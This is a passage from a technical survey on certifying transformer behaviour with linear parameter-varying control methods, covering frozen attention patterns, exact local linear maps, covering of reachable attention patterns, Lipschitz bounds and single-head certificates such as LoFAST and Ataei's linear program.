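Fixing the scale $r_i$ for every token makes the step linear apart from the constant $b$. With $R$ as the diagonal matrix of these scales, the attention layer becomes

$$x' = \Big( I + \sum_{h=1}^{H} (\Pi_h R) \otimes (W_h G M) \Big)\, x + \text{constant}$$

The constant causes no trouble because every row of $\Pi_h$ sums to one, so each token receives the same vector $\sum_h W_h b$ whatever the pattern is. But the attention weights and the scales now multiply each other, so the matrix is no longer jointly affine in them. A proof can either treat each product $a_{ij} r_j$ as one scheduling variable or make normalization a separate step.

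Batch normalization avoids the problem because its scales no longer change after training and can be merged into the neighboring matrices. This made the vision transformer benchmark easier to verify. Elhage and colleagues suggest training language models with batch normalization to make them easier to analyze.

The MLP needs many more fixed numbers. GPT-2 uses an activation function called GELU, which multiplies its input $u$ by a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $u$ increases. Call this factor the activation ratio $\rho$. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's two matrices and $b_1$ and $b_2$ its biases, then

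$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = W_2\, \mathrm{diag}(\rho)\,(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2$$

Once every ratio is fixed, this is linear in $z$ apart from constants. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of their main analysis and wrote that GELU prevents the linearization that works for attention. Fixing the ratios avoids this problem but requires one scheduling variable for every neuron at every token.

The older ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is easier to handle because its ratio stays the same throughout a region of inputs. The ratio is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, whereas a GELU ratio changes with almost any change in its input.

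### Counting the scheduling variables

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Row $i$ of each head's attention pattern has $i$ weights that sum to one, so $i - 1$ of them are free. Each of the 12 blocks normalizes every token twice, and there is one more normalization after the last block, so each token has 25 scales. Each block's MLP has 3,072 neurons. The table gives the totals for a 20-token input and for the longest input the model accepts.

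| Quantity to fix | Number for $n$ tokens | 20 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free attention weights | $72\,n(n-1)$ | 27,360 | 75,423,744 |
| Normalization scales | $25\,n$ | 500 | 25,600 |
| Activation ratios | $36{,}864\,n$ | 737,280 | 37,748,736 |
| Total | | 765,140 | 113,198,080 |

For the short input, attention accounts for less than 4% of the total, and attention weights outnumber activation ratios only beyond 513 tokens. The phrase "once its attention pattern is fixed" therefore describes an attention layer correctly but leaves out most of what makes a whole transformer nonlinear. One could schedule only the attention weights and bound the MLPs with an existing method, but the result would be a hybrid rather than an LPV proof of the whole network.

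The 765,140 scheduling variables are also far from independent, because the 15,360 numbers in twenty token vectors determine all of them. If an attacker can change only one token, the 768 numbers in that token's vector determine the scheduling variables. An embedding that lets each variable change separately therefore includes many combinations of values that no input produces.

### Layers as time steps

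An LPV system evolves in steps, which in a transformer can be either layers or tokens. If the layers are the steps, the state is the stacked vector of all tokens, and each layer multiplies it by a matrix that depends on the scheduling values at that layer. This is the finite chain from the previous section, with a constant entry added to the state for the biases.

Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment for the attention-only case. Run the model once and record every attention pattern. Then run it again with the recorded patterns in place of the computed ones. In the second run the output is a linear function of the tokens. For two layers with one head each, multiplying out gives

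$$(I + \Pi_2 \otimes W_2)(I + \Pi_1 \otimes W_1) = I + \Pi_1 \otimes W_1 + \Pi_2 \otimes W_2 + (\Pi_2 \Pi_1) \otimes (W_2 W_1)$$

The last term describes information that passes through both heads. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head, because $\Pi_2 \Pi_1$ is again a matrix of non-negative weights whose rows sum to one. Expanding all 12 layers of GPT-2 small this way, even without the MLPs, would give $13^{12}$ terms, about 23 trillion, so a proof would have to work through the layers one at a time.

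The second head computes its queries and keys from token vectors that the first head has written into, so $\Pi_2$ depends on $\Pi_1$. The expansion does not show this dependence, but the "induction heads" in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied rely on it. These heads continue a repeated phrase by finding the token that followed the current one earlier in the text. They can find it only because a head in the first layer has added information about the previous token to each token's vector. A scheduling set that lets the two patterns vary independently would include cases where the second head's pattern relies on information that the first head did not write.

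### Tokens as time steps

The other choice treats the text itself as time, as Mamba does. The attention layer then reads one token per step and carries a state forward. Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models*, developed a "Dynamical Systems Framework" that puts attention, state-space models and recurrent networks in this common form. For attention it requires the weight to split into a part that depends on the query and a part that depends on the key:

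$$a_{ij} = \frac{\phi(q_i) \cdot \psi(k_j)}{\eta_i}$$

Here $\phi$ and $\psi$ turn queries and keys into lists of $F$ features, and $\eta_i$ is a normalizing number. The layer can then add up the products of values and key features as it goes, without keeping the earlier tokens. Up to a shift of index, the construction is

$$m_i = \frac{\eta_{i-1}}{\eta_i}\, m_{i-1} + \frac{1}{\eta_i}\, v_i \otimes \psi(k_i), \qquad y_i = \big(I \otimes \phi(q_i)^\top\big)\, m_i$$

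where $m_i$ is the state and $y_i$ the weighted sum of values. The factor $\eta_{i-1}/\eta_i$ replaces the old normalizing number with the new one. This is an LPV system whose transition matrix is a single number $\lambda_i = \eta_{i-1}/\eta_i$ times the identity.

Softmax attention splits in this way only if the list of features is infinite. Its weights contain $e^{q \cdot k}$ (with the factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ absorbed into the query), which equals the series

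$$e^{q \cdot k} = 1 + q \cdot k + \frac{(q \cdot k)^2}{2!} + \frac{(q \cdot k)^3}{3!} + \cdots$$

Each power of the dot product can be written as a dot product between features of the query and features of the key. For the square, the features are all products of two entries from the same vector. The series has infinitely many terms, so this construction needs infinitely many features. In fact, no finite list of features can reproduce the exponential exactly. With $F$ features, the table of values $\phi(q_i) \cdot \psi(k_j)$ has rank at most $F$, however many queries and keys it covers. But if we take $F + 1$ different vectors and use each as both query and key, the table of exponentials has rank $F + 1$.

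Cutting the series off still leaves a large state and can be very inaccurate, and a proof would have to account for the error. For GPT-2's 64-entry queries, stopping after the cubic term leaves 47,905 features, which makes a state of about 3 million numbers for each head. The shortened series gives 6.33 instead of 7.39 for a score of 2, and 228 instead of 22,026 for a score of 10.

For inputs of limited length, the model can instead simply store every past key and value, as language models do in practice. The state is then finite but grows with each token. The infinite list is needed only if the state must stay the same size for texts of any length.

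One could also replace softmax attention with a form that has finitely many features, but this changes the model. Sieber and colleagues trained versions with 70 million parameters on Wikipedia text and measured perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better). Perplexity was 13.15 with softmax attention and 17.42 with linear attention, which has finitely many features. On a synthetic recall task, linear attention's performance approached that of softmax as its state grew.

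*Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* uses the token recurrence to measure how long trained models remember. In general the eigenvalues at individual steps do not determine how an LPV system behaves, as the unstable pair of stable matrices showed. Here they do set how strongly a past token still counts, because every transition matrix is a multiple of the identity. The state's contribution from token $j$ reaches token $t$ multiplied by

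$$\lambda_{j+1} \lambda_{j+2} \cdots \lambda_t = \frac{\eta_j}{\eta_t}$$

A single factor can exceed 1. In the worked row of attention, the exponentials add up to 11.1. If they added up to 30 for the previous token, which has a different query, then $\lambda = 30/11.1 \approx 2.7$. In an ordinary linear system, this would suggest instability. In attention, the layer is only giving old information more weight again, and a later factor can undo this.

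The study compared six kinds of model, from softmax attention to Mamba-2, on five tasks. Models that did well on tasks with long-range dependencies tended to have many eigenvalues near 1, while the distribution of eigenvalues peaked near 0 on tasks that need selective recall. Softmax attention had both very small and very large eigenvalues on all five tasks. The eigenvalues were measured on the sequences the models processed, so they give no bound for other inputs.

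Layers are the more practical time axis for verification because they allow an exact finite description of softmax attention, though only for a fixed number of tokens. Using tokens as the time axis could in principle give bounds that hold at any sequence length, like the ratio bound for Mamba, but exact softmax attention has no finite, fixed-size state to which one could apply an LMI.

### An exact linear map at one input

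Fixing everything at once does work on large models. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, computed a linear map that reproduces the final output vector of a language model for a given text. The method handles Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. These models have almost no bias terms, so the map needs no added constant. It has one matrix for each input token:

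$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\, x_i^*$$

The star marks the values at the chosen text. To get the matrices, Golden uses the software that normally computes derivatives for training. A command called "detach" makes it treat a quantity as a constant, and Golden applies this to the attention weights, the normalization scales and the nonlinear factors in the MLPs. The output stays the same, but the derivative the software returns is that of the frozen network. Golden calls it the detached Jacobian. (A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a function with several inputs and outputs.)

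The true Jacobian also includes the effect of the input on the quantities that Golden freezes. For one attention head with normalized tokens $z_j$, a small change $dz$ alters the output by

$$dy_i = \sum_j a_{ij} W_h\, dz_j + \sum_j da_{ij}\, W_h z_j$$

The detached Jacobian keeps the first sum and drops the second. Like the frozen factor in the earlier example $x(1-x)$, it gives the right output but the wrong response to small changes. The true Jacobian gives the right response to small changes, but multiplying it by the input gives the wrong output. In the example, the true slope times the input is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, while the output is 0.21.

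The true and detached Jacobians differ even more for normalization. If we ignore $\delta$ and the bias, doubling a token vector leaves its normalized version unchanged, so the true Jacobian maps the vector to zero, while the detached one maps it to the normalized output.

Golden's maps reproduce the output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in double precision. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, reports errors of about $10^{-6}$ in single precision and $10^{-3}$ in half precision. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, as expected if rounding is its only source. The true Jacobian does not come close to reproducing the output.

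This confirms that the list of things to fix is complete for these architectures, but it is a weak test of anything more, because infinitely many matrices send a given $x^*$ to a given $y^*$. Even freezing can produce more than one matrix. Llama's MLPs multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, $\mathrm{Swish}(Wx)$ and $Zx$, where $\mathrm{Swish}(u)$ is $u$ times a factor between 0 and 1. Golden freezes $\mathrm{Swish}(Wx)$ and keeps $Zx$ linear. Freezing $Zx$ and the factor inside Swish, while keeping $Wx$ linear, would give the same output with a different matrix. The same choice arises in an LPV proof, where it can affect how tight the bound is.

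Golden describes the map as "pointwise" linear. It holds at the one input, differs strongly even a short distance away, and has to be recomputed for every text. A steering experiment illustrates how much a map retains of the text it was computed for. Golden computed the map for "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B, applied it to the text "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into the model's own activations. The model continued with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Exactness at one input does not establish whether a frozen map can prove anything about other inputs.

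The computation is practical for short texts. For eight tokens, Golden computed one matrix per token in Llama 3.2 3B in about 10 seconds on one GPU. Each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries. For texts of up to 100 tokens, Golden used an approximation that finds only the 16 most important directions of each matrix.

### Why heads attend where they do

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) presents a method for tracing how language models arrive at their answers. The method replaces a model's MLPs with a second network whose units, called features, often correspond to recognizable concepts. For a given text, it freezes the attention patterns and normalization scales and adds a correction wherever the replacement is inexact. The features' direct effects on one another are then linear, and a diagram called an attribution graph displays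 them.

The corrected replacement matches the original model exactly on that text, much like Golden's maps, but it may respond differently to changes. When Ameisen and colleagues tested this by perturbing features, the replacement predicted the effects fairly well a few layers later but much worse many layers later. Some of this error comes from the imperfect features rather than from freezing.

The graphs also omit the reasons for the attention patterns. In one example, the text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after another "Aunt", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. When the model has to pick the year in which World War II ended from three options, the graph likewise starts from the correct option without showing how the model came to attend to it.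 Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

A follow-up by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fills in part of the gap. Suppose the vector at the query's position is a sum of features $f_a$ and the vector at the key's position is a sum of features $g_b$. Leaving out normalization, biases and the factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, the score is

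$$s = \sum_{a,b} f_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_b$$

Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. In the "Aunt Sally" example, important pairs include a feature for names of aunts and uncles at the word "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the keys of selected heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

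In the same experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that later heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" when an earlier head stops doing so. Freezing prevents that response, so a frozen model can overstate the effect of a change as well as understate it.

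The formula explains attention scores, not attention weights. Softmax normalizes the scores across all positions, so a token may receive a large weight because its own score is high or because the others are low. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the terms at every position but have no automatic way to pick out the ones that lower another position's score. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) use a single run of the unmodified model to look for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a particular pair of tokens. Both methods explain the attention pattern on one text, whereas an LPV proof requires limits on the patterns that any admissible input can produce.

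## Fixing one attention pattern versus covering all reachable patterns

Golden's maps are exact, but each one describes a single text. A proof about a set of inputs has to deal with every schedule the set can produce, where a schedule is one complete choice of values for the scheduling variables. The argument for such a proof has five premises:

1. With the schedule fixed, the network is linear.
2. The scheduling set contains every schedule that an admissible input can produce.
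3. A bound that holds for every schedule in the set also holds for the network.
4. Checking the whole set is affordable.
5. The bound is tight enough to be useful.

The network is indeed linear, apart from constants, once the attention weights, normalization scales and activation ratios are all fixed. The step from the scheduling set to the network also holds. Write $F(p, x)$ for the output of the frozen network with schedule $p$ on input $x$, and $p(x)$ for the schedule that $x$ produces. If $\mathcal{X}$ is the admissible set and $\mathcal{S}$ the scheduling set, then

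$$c \cdot f(x) = c \cdot F(p(x), x) \le \max_{p \in \mathcal{S},\; x' \in \mathcal{X}} c \cdot F(p, x')$$

because the pair $(p(x), x)$ is among the pairs on the right. The other premises are less secure. Finding a valid scheduling set is itself a verification problem, and only experiments can settle whether the check is affordable and the bound tight.

### A head with two keys

A very small head shows what can go right and wrong. A single number $u$ between −0.5 and 0.5 describes the input. The head reads from two keys with scores $2u$ and 0, so the weight on the first key is

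$$a(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2u}}$$

which lies between 0.269 and 0.731. The second key has value 0, so the output is $a(u)$ times the value of the first key. Consider two versions of this head, one where that value is $1 + u$ and one where it is $1 - u$.

| Value of first key | True output range | Frozen at $u = 0$ | Covering |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 + u$ | 0.134 to 1.097 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.134 to 1.097 |
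| $1 - u$ | 0.366 to 0.500 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.134 to 1.097 |

Freezing keeps the weight at 0.5 and lets only the value vary. For the value $1 + u$, this gives a maximum of 0.75, but the real head outputs 1.097 at $u = 0.5$. A verifier that relied on the frozen head would therefore wrongly conclude that the output never exceeds 0.8. For the value $1 - u$, the frozen maximum happens to be a valid bound, but the frozen computation alone does not show which of the two maxima is valid.

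Covering all reachable patterns lets the attention weight range from 0.269 to 0.731 and the value range independently from 0.5 to 1.5. The output is linear in each when the other is fixed, so checking the four corners is enough to bound it. The resulting range is valid for both versions. It is exact for $1 + u$, but for $1 - u$ it is about seven times as wide as the true range and can't prove the limit of 0.8, even though the output never exceeds 0.5.

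### One token sets both the score and the value

If the value is $1 + u$, raising $u$ raises both the weight and the value, so both are largest at the same input. If the value is $1 - u$, the weight is largest at $u = 0.5$ and the value is largest at $u = -0.5$. Covering all reachable patterns still combines the largest weight with the largest value, which no input does, because it treats the two as independent even though the same token determines both.

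Better intervals can't fix this, because both versions of the head have the same weight interval and the same value interval. A method that uses only these intervals must return the same bound for both, and that bound must be at least 1.097 to be valid for $1 + u$. Ataei uses a similar pair of two-key heads to show that no bound based only on score intervals and value ranges can avoid a first-order gap. A more accurate certificate has to relate the scores to the values.

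In this example, shrinking the input set increases the relative error. If $u$ varies only between −0.1 and 0.1, covering gives a range about 39 times too wide. Near $u = 0$, the rising weight and the falling value nearly cancel, so the true output changes by only about $u^2/2$. Few trained heads are likely to cancel this closely, so a relative error this large is possible but probably not typical.

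One remedy is to divide the input set and cover each piece separately. Dividing the original interval into ten equal pieces gives bounds of 0.345 and 0.550, a range about 1.5 times as wide as the true one. But this works well only when few numbers vary, because ten pieces in each of 768 directions would make $10^{768}$ pieces.

Another remedy in control engineering is to limit how fast the schedule changes. *Dynamic State-Feedback Control for LPV Systems* (2025) distinguishes slowly varying parameters, which have their own stability conditions, from parameters that may change arbitrarily fast. Such a limit does not help much when the layers of a transformer are the time steps, because consecutive layers have different heads and nothing requires their attention patterns to be similar. The missing relation in the example also lies within one layer, where a limit on changes between layers has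 no effect.

### Finding the reachable patterns

To cover a head, one first needs limits on its attention weights. If each score $s_l$ lies in a known interval from $s_l^{\mathrm{lo}}$ to $s_l^{\mathrm{hi}}$, the largest possible weight on key $j$ occurs when its own score is as high as possible and all others are as low as possible:

$$a_j^{\mathrm{hi}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne j} e^{\,s_l^{\mathrm{lo}} - s_j^{\mathrm{hi}}}}$$

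Exchanging "hi" and "lo" gives the smallest weight. In the example, the first score lies between −1 and 1 and the second is 0, so the largest weight is 0.731 and the smallest is 0.269. Ataei uses these intervals in a "pattern polytope" certificate for a single head, which pairs the worst attention pattern within these intervals with the largest possible value of every key. This covers all reachable patterns and gives 1.097 for the two-key head.

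The formula reduces bounding the attention weights to bounding the scores. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so computing exact bounds over boxes is again NP-hard. For boxes centered at zero, a semidefinite relaxation can estimate the largest score to within a factor of 1.785. Any valid upper bound can be used in a proof, but a loose one enlarges the scheduling set.

The difficulty grows after the first layer because the second layer computes its scores from the first layer's outputs. A valid interval for those scores requires a bound on the first layer's outputs over all admissible inputs. An LPV proof needs such bounds either from another verifier or from its own layer-by-layer computation. If it uses its own, loose bounds on one layer widen the scheduling set of the next.

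Running the model on many inputs and recording the patterns that occur is not enough for a proof, because the samples can miss reachable patterns. *Affine Linear Parameter-Varying Embedding of Nonlinear Models with Improved Accuracy* similarly uses simulated trajectories, but to select a smaller set of scheduling variables. If we sampled the two-key head only at $u = -0.25$, 0 and 0.25, the weights would range from 0.378 to 0.622. Covering only that range of weights, even with the full range of values, would give an upper bound of 0.934, which is below the true maximum of 1.097 for the value $1 + u$.

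Another scheduling set needs no computation. Attention weights and GELU ratios always lie between 0 and 1, and a normalization scale can't exceed $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, which is about 316 in GPT-2. This set certainly contains every reachable combination of these values, but a bound that allows every token's scale to reach 316 is unlikely to prove anything. For the two-key heads, allowing every attention pattern widens the bounds to 0 and 1.5.

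Checking even a good set can take a lot of computation. Tools such as *GriD-LMIA* (2026) reduce the infinitely many matrix inequalities of a continuous set to a finite list that a solver can handle. Solvers usually need only 5 to 50 iterations, according to a rule of thumb cited in *Guarantees for data-driven control of nonlinear systems using semidefinite programming* (Martin, Schön and Allgöwer, 2023), but each iteration can be very large. For 20 tokens in GPT-2 small, a single unrestricted matrix $P$ has about 118 million unknown entries.

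### Gain and incremental gain

The inequality at the start of this section applies to a single run, so it can bound the gain but not the incremental gain. Control engineers have had problems because they overlooked this difference.

Koelewijn, Sales Mazzoccante and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Guaranteeing Asymptotic Stability in LPV Control of Nonlinear Systems*, studied the system $\dot{x} = -x - x^3 + u$. They wrote it in LPV form, with the scheduling variable $\rho = x^2$ allowed to range from 0 to 9, and added a controller meant to bring $x$ to a chosen target. The usual LPV computation gave a gain of 0.98, which met the design requirements. In simulation, the controller reached the target of 0.5 when the constant disturbance was small. With disturbances of −7 and −8, the system oscillated around the target without settling, although $\rho$ stayed within its permitted range.

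The gain bound was correct, but it was a mistake to infer from it that the system would settle at every target. In a linear system, stability at zero implies stability at every other equilibrium, but this inference fails when the schedule depends on the state. Koelewijn and colleagues conclude that such cases need a notion of stability that does not refer to a particular equilibrium.

Attention shows the same difference between gain and incremental gain. A weighted average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, so every attention pattern satisfies

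$$\Big\| \sum_j a_{ij} v_j \Big\| \le \max_j \|v_j\|$$

This bounds the gain of a head for any number of tokens without any information about scores. But Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that ordinary attention has no finite incremental gain over all inputs. In their terms it is not Lipschitz. (A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it.)

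The proof already works when tokens are single numbers. Suppose a token $x_1$ attends to itself and to two others, $T$ and $-T$, with each token serving as its own query, key and value. At $x_1 = 0$, all scores are zero and so is the output. With $T = 10$, raising $x_1$ to 0.1 raises the output to 5.76, about 58 times the change. With $T = 100$, raising $x_1$ to 0.01 raises the output to 57.5, about 5,750 times the change. The derivative at $x_1 = 0$ is the variance of the three tokens plus 1/3, so the sensitivity grows without limit as $T$ increases. The gain stays bounded because the output never exceeds $T$.

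The blow-up requires ever larger tokens, and layer normalization keeps these from reaching the attention heads. In GPT-2 small, a normalized token has length at most $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ before the learned gain and bias are applied. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that all existing upper bounds require bounded inputs and argues that this is not a serious restriction in practice. It does not restrict verification if the admissible set is bounded, but the constant may still be far too large to use. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes bounds that grow with both sequence length and token size.

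Kim and colleagues also proposed a version of attention that is Lipschitz for all inputs. It computes scores from the distance between query and key instead of their dot product, and uses the same matrix to produce both. The guarantee applies only to models built with this version of attention.

### The term that freezing omits

The extra sensitivity comes from the changes in the weights, which Golden's detached Jacobian leaves out. A small change $ds_{ij}$ in the scores changes the weights by

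$$da_{ij} = a_{ij} \Big( ds_{ij} - \sum_l a_{il}\, ds_{il} \Big)$$

Write $\bar{v}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ for the weighted average of the values. Its change is then

$$d\bar{v}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, dv_j + \sum_j a_{ij} (v_j - \bar{v}_i)\, ds_{ij}$$

The first sum is the response of the frozen head. The second is the covariance between the values and the changes in score, with the attention weights as probabilities. It is zero if the head reads from a single token or if all the tokens it reads from have the same value. It is large when attention is divided among tokens with very different values and their scores change by different amounts.

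In the two-key heads at $u = 0$, the covariance term contributes a slope of 0.5. When the value is $1 + u$, the frozen term also contributes 0.5, so the true slope is 1 and the frozen head has half of it. When the value is $1 - u$, the frozen term contributes −0.5, so the two terms cancel and the true slope is zero.

### Local Lipschitz bounds

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bound the two terms separately. If $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the tokens that the head reads, and $J$ is the derivative of the head before its output matrix, then

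$$\|J\| \le \|W_V\| \Big( \|\Pi\| + 2\, \|X\|^2\, \|A\| \max_i \|M_i\| \Big), \qquad A = \frac{W_Q^\top W_K}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, $\Pi$ is the attention pattern, and $M_i$ is the derivative of the softmax for row $i$. If $a_{(1)}$ and $a_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights in that row, then

$$\|M_i\| \le a_{(1)} \big( 1 - a_{(1)} + a_{(2)} \big)$$

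This estimate is at most 0.5, when two tokens share all the attention equally. It falls to zero when one token gets all the attention, and is also small when attention is spread evenly over many tokens. For the worked row with weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the estimate is 0.385 and the exact norm is 0.371. On the heads of a large vision transformer, Yudin and colleagues found that the estimate was on average 3.5% too high, compared with 85% for an earlier one.

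Earlier bounds on the whole derivative used only the sizes of the weights and tokens. The bound from a method called Specformer grows with the square of the number of tokens, while the bound of Castin and colleagues grows only with the square root. The bound of Yudin and colleagues can grow faster than the square root in the worst case, but it was the tightest in their tests on 5,000 images with 196 tokens each.

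These values describe the slope at particular inputs. Certifying a whole ball of inputs requires an upper bound on the slope everywhere in the ball. That again raises the question of which attention patterns are reachable.

Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, avoid part of this problem by comparing every perturbed input with the one original input. A local Lipschitz constant has to cover any two inputs in the ball, which is more than a robustness proof needs. Their method, called LoFAST, starts from an exact identity. For a layer with a residual connection, in the notation of the previous section,

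$$f(x') - f(x) = \Big( I + \sum_h \Pi_h(x) \otimes W_h \Big)(x' - x) + \sum_h \Big( \big(\Pi_h(x') - \Pi_h(x)\big) \otimes W_h \Big)\, x'$$

The first part is the response of the layer frozen at $x$. Over all changes to $x$ of a given length, the maximum size of this response is exactly that length times the largest singular value of the frozen layer's matrix. The second part corrects for the change in the attention pattern. LoFAST bounds this correction using the limited steepness of the softmax, and including it makes the analysis of the frozen layer sound.

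For one attention layer and a perturbation of size 0.1, LoFAST gave a proven upper bound of 0.294 on the output change, and a gradient attack produced a change of 0.286. The Specformer bound was 197. Havens and colleagues report that the part of their bound with the attention pattern frozen dominates, so changes in the pattern mattered little in this setting.

That may not hold elsewhere. The certified accuracies of whole networks depended heavily on training that kept the weight matrices small. LoFAST also bounds the two parts separately, so it can't account for cancellation between them. Even with the exact maximum size of each part, this approach would only bound the $1 - u$ head's output between −0.097 and 1.097, which is looser than the bound from covering.

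Havens and colleagues applied the bound layer by layer to small vision transformers. On a three-layer network with perturbations of size 0.02, their method, LoFAST, certified 29.1% of the test images and took 0.055 seconds per image. The verifier α,β-CROWN certified 41.2% but took 6.7 seconds per image. At size 0.05, LoFAST certified slightly more images than α,β-CROWN, 16.0% against 14.1%.

### A contraction condition for control loops

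A transformer inside a control loop runs again and again, and its outputs affect its later inputs. Small differences could then accumulate without end, so an incremental bound that holds at every step is much more valuable than in a single pass. Marino, Modugno and Cognetti (2026), in *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, give a condition under which they do not. Their transformer reads recent observations and adjusts the objective of a controller for drones and other robots. They treat it as a system with a state $z_k$ and observations $p_k$:

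$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{LN}\big(\alpha_1 z_k + \mathrm{Attn}(z_k, p_k)\big), \qquad z_{k+1} = \alpha_2 \hat{z} + \mathrm{MLP}(\hat{z})$$

The condition multiplies a bound on the incremental gain of each stage and requires the product to be below 1:

$$\Big( \alpha_2 + \prod_m \|W_m\| \Big) \cdot \kappa \cdot \Big( \alpha_1 + \|W_O\| \sum_h \frac{T}{2\sqrt{d_k}}\, \|W_V^h\|\, \|W_Q^h\|\, \|W_K^h\| \Big) < 1$$

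The $W_m$ are the matrices of the MLP, $\kappa$ bounds the incremental gain of the normalization, and $T$ is the number of time steps in the observation window. The norm of a matrix here is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. If the condition holds, the effect of a different initial state decays to zero, and a bounded difference in observations causes only a bounded difference in the state.

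The queries in this design come from the state, while the keys and values come from the observations, so the state can affect the attention output only by changing the attention pattern. The sum over heads in the condition bounds this effect, which a model with a frozen pattern omits.

The assumptions are restrictive. The observations must be small enough that the absolute values of each token's entries sum to at most 1, and the residual connections must shrink their input, with $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ below 1. The attention term also grows in proportion to the window. Marino and colleagues raise the small constant in the normalization to about 0.1 during training, because tokens with little variation would otherwise make $\kappa$ very large. They train the network to meet the condition, so their method is more a way to design a stable transformer than to verify an existing one. GPT-2's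 residual connections pass on their input at full size, so a bound that adds each branch's gain to that of the connection can never fall below 1.

### Published work closest to the LPV approach

No published paper seems to carry out the five-premise argument for a whole transformer. It is hard to be certain because control engineers use several names for closely related ideas, including quasi-LPV models, gain scheduling and linear differential inclusions. LoFAST comes close because it certifies whole networks and starts from the frozen layer, but it bounds the error of one frozen pattern instead of covering all reachable ones.

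Control theorists have studied attention with variable weights to understand how tokens behave as depth increases. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre et al., 2026) compares attention to consensus models, in which agents repeatedly move toward a weighted average of one another's positions. Unlike in most such models, the weights in attention are nonlinear functions of the state. Several results show that tokens converge to a single point as depth increases, at first only for one head with very simple weight matrices and later for more general ones. The analysis leaves out the MLPs and describes the limit of infinite depth, so it gives no bound on the output of a trained model.

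*The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025), which aims to shrink models during training, uses the LPV form for selective state-space models. In principle, its method needs a set of Lyapunov inequalities for each possible input, and a single solution that works for all inputs may not exist. The paper's alternative, which takes less computation, is to average the dynamics over the inputs. This can be good enough for compression, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the worst input.

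Robust control offers another approach based on quadratic constraints, which are inequalities that a nonlinear component always satisfies. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019) uses them to express the verification of ordinary neural networks as a semidefinite program. There appears to be no published version for softmax attention. *Successive convex optimization for transformer encoder model predictive control* (2026) comes closer by writing each product of a query and a key as the difference of two convex functions and adding convex bounds for the softmax, but it uses them to choose control actions rather than to certify a network.

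Ataei's second certificate for a single head also leads to a semidefinite program. The program's variables include the products of attention weights and token changes, which restores some of the relation between score and value that covering leaves out.

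## How accurate the covering method is on a single attention head

Covering is only worthwhile if its bounds are tight, and the best evidence of how tight they are comes from single attention heads. Ataei proved a limit on how loose the pattern polytope certificate can be, then measured how loose it is on every head of GPT-2 small. The paper does not mention LPV systems, so calling this certificate a form of covering is an interpretation, but the two calculations are the same when the polytope is used as the scheduling set.

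### The certificate as a linear program

Write $h_j = c \cdot W_O v_j$ for the value of token $j$ along the specification, and $h_j^{\max}$ for the largest number this can be over the admissible inputs. If the pattern is fixed and the tokens vary independently, the head's largest output is $\sum_j a_j h_j^{\max}$. The certificate maximizes this sum over the pattern:

$$\max_a \sum_j a_j h_j^{\max} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_j = 1, \quad a_j^{\mathrm{lo}} \le a_j \le a_j^{\mathrm{hi}}, \quad \sum_j |a_j - \hat{a}_j| \le \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

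Here $\hat{a}$ is the attention pattern at the midpoints of the score intervals, and $\Delta$ is the width of the widest interval. The last constraint holds because, when the scores change, the total change in the softmax's attention weights is at most half the difference between the largest and smallest score changes. Each score lies within $\Delta/2$ of its midpoint, so that difference is at most $\Delta$. Without this constraint, about twice as much attention could move in a head with many equally weighted tokens.

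A greedy procedure, which Ataei proves is optimal, solves this linear program without a general solver. It starts from $\hat{a}$ and moves attention from the tokens with the lowest $h_j^{\max}$ to those with the highest, until a limit stops the transfer or the transfer no longer raises the sum. Its running time grows like $n \log n$, the time it takes to sort the tokens. For a million tokens it took 1.4 seconds, not counting the time to find the score intervals and the largest values.

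As an example, we let every score and value in the attention row worked out in the first section move by up to 0.1.

| Token | Original weight | Allowed weights | Largest value | Weight after the transfer |
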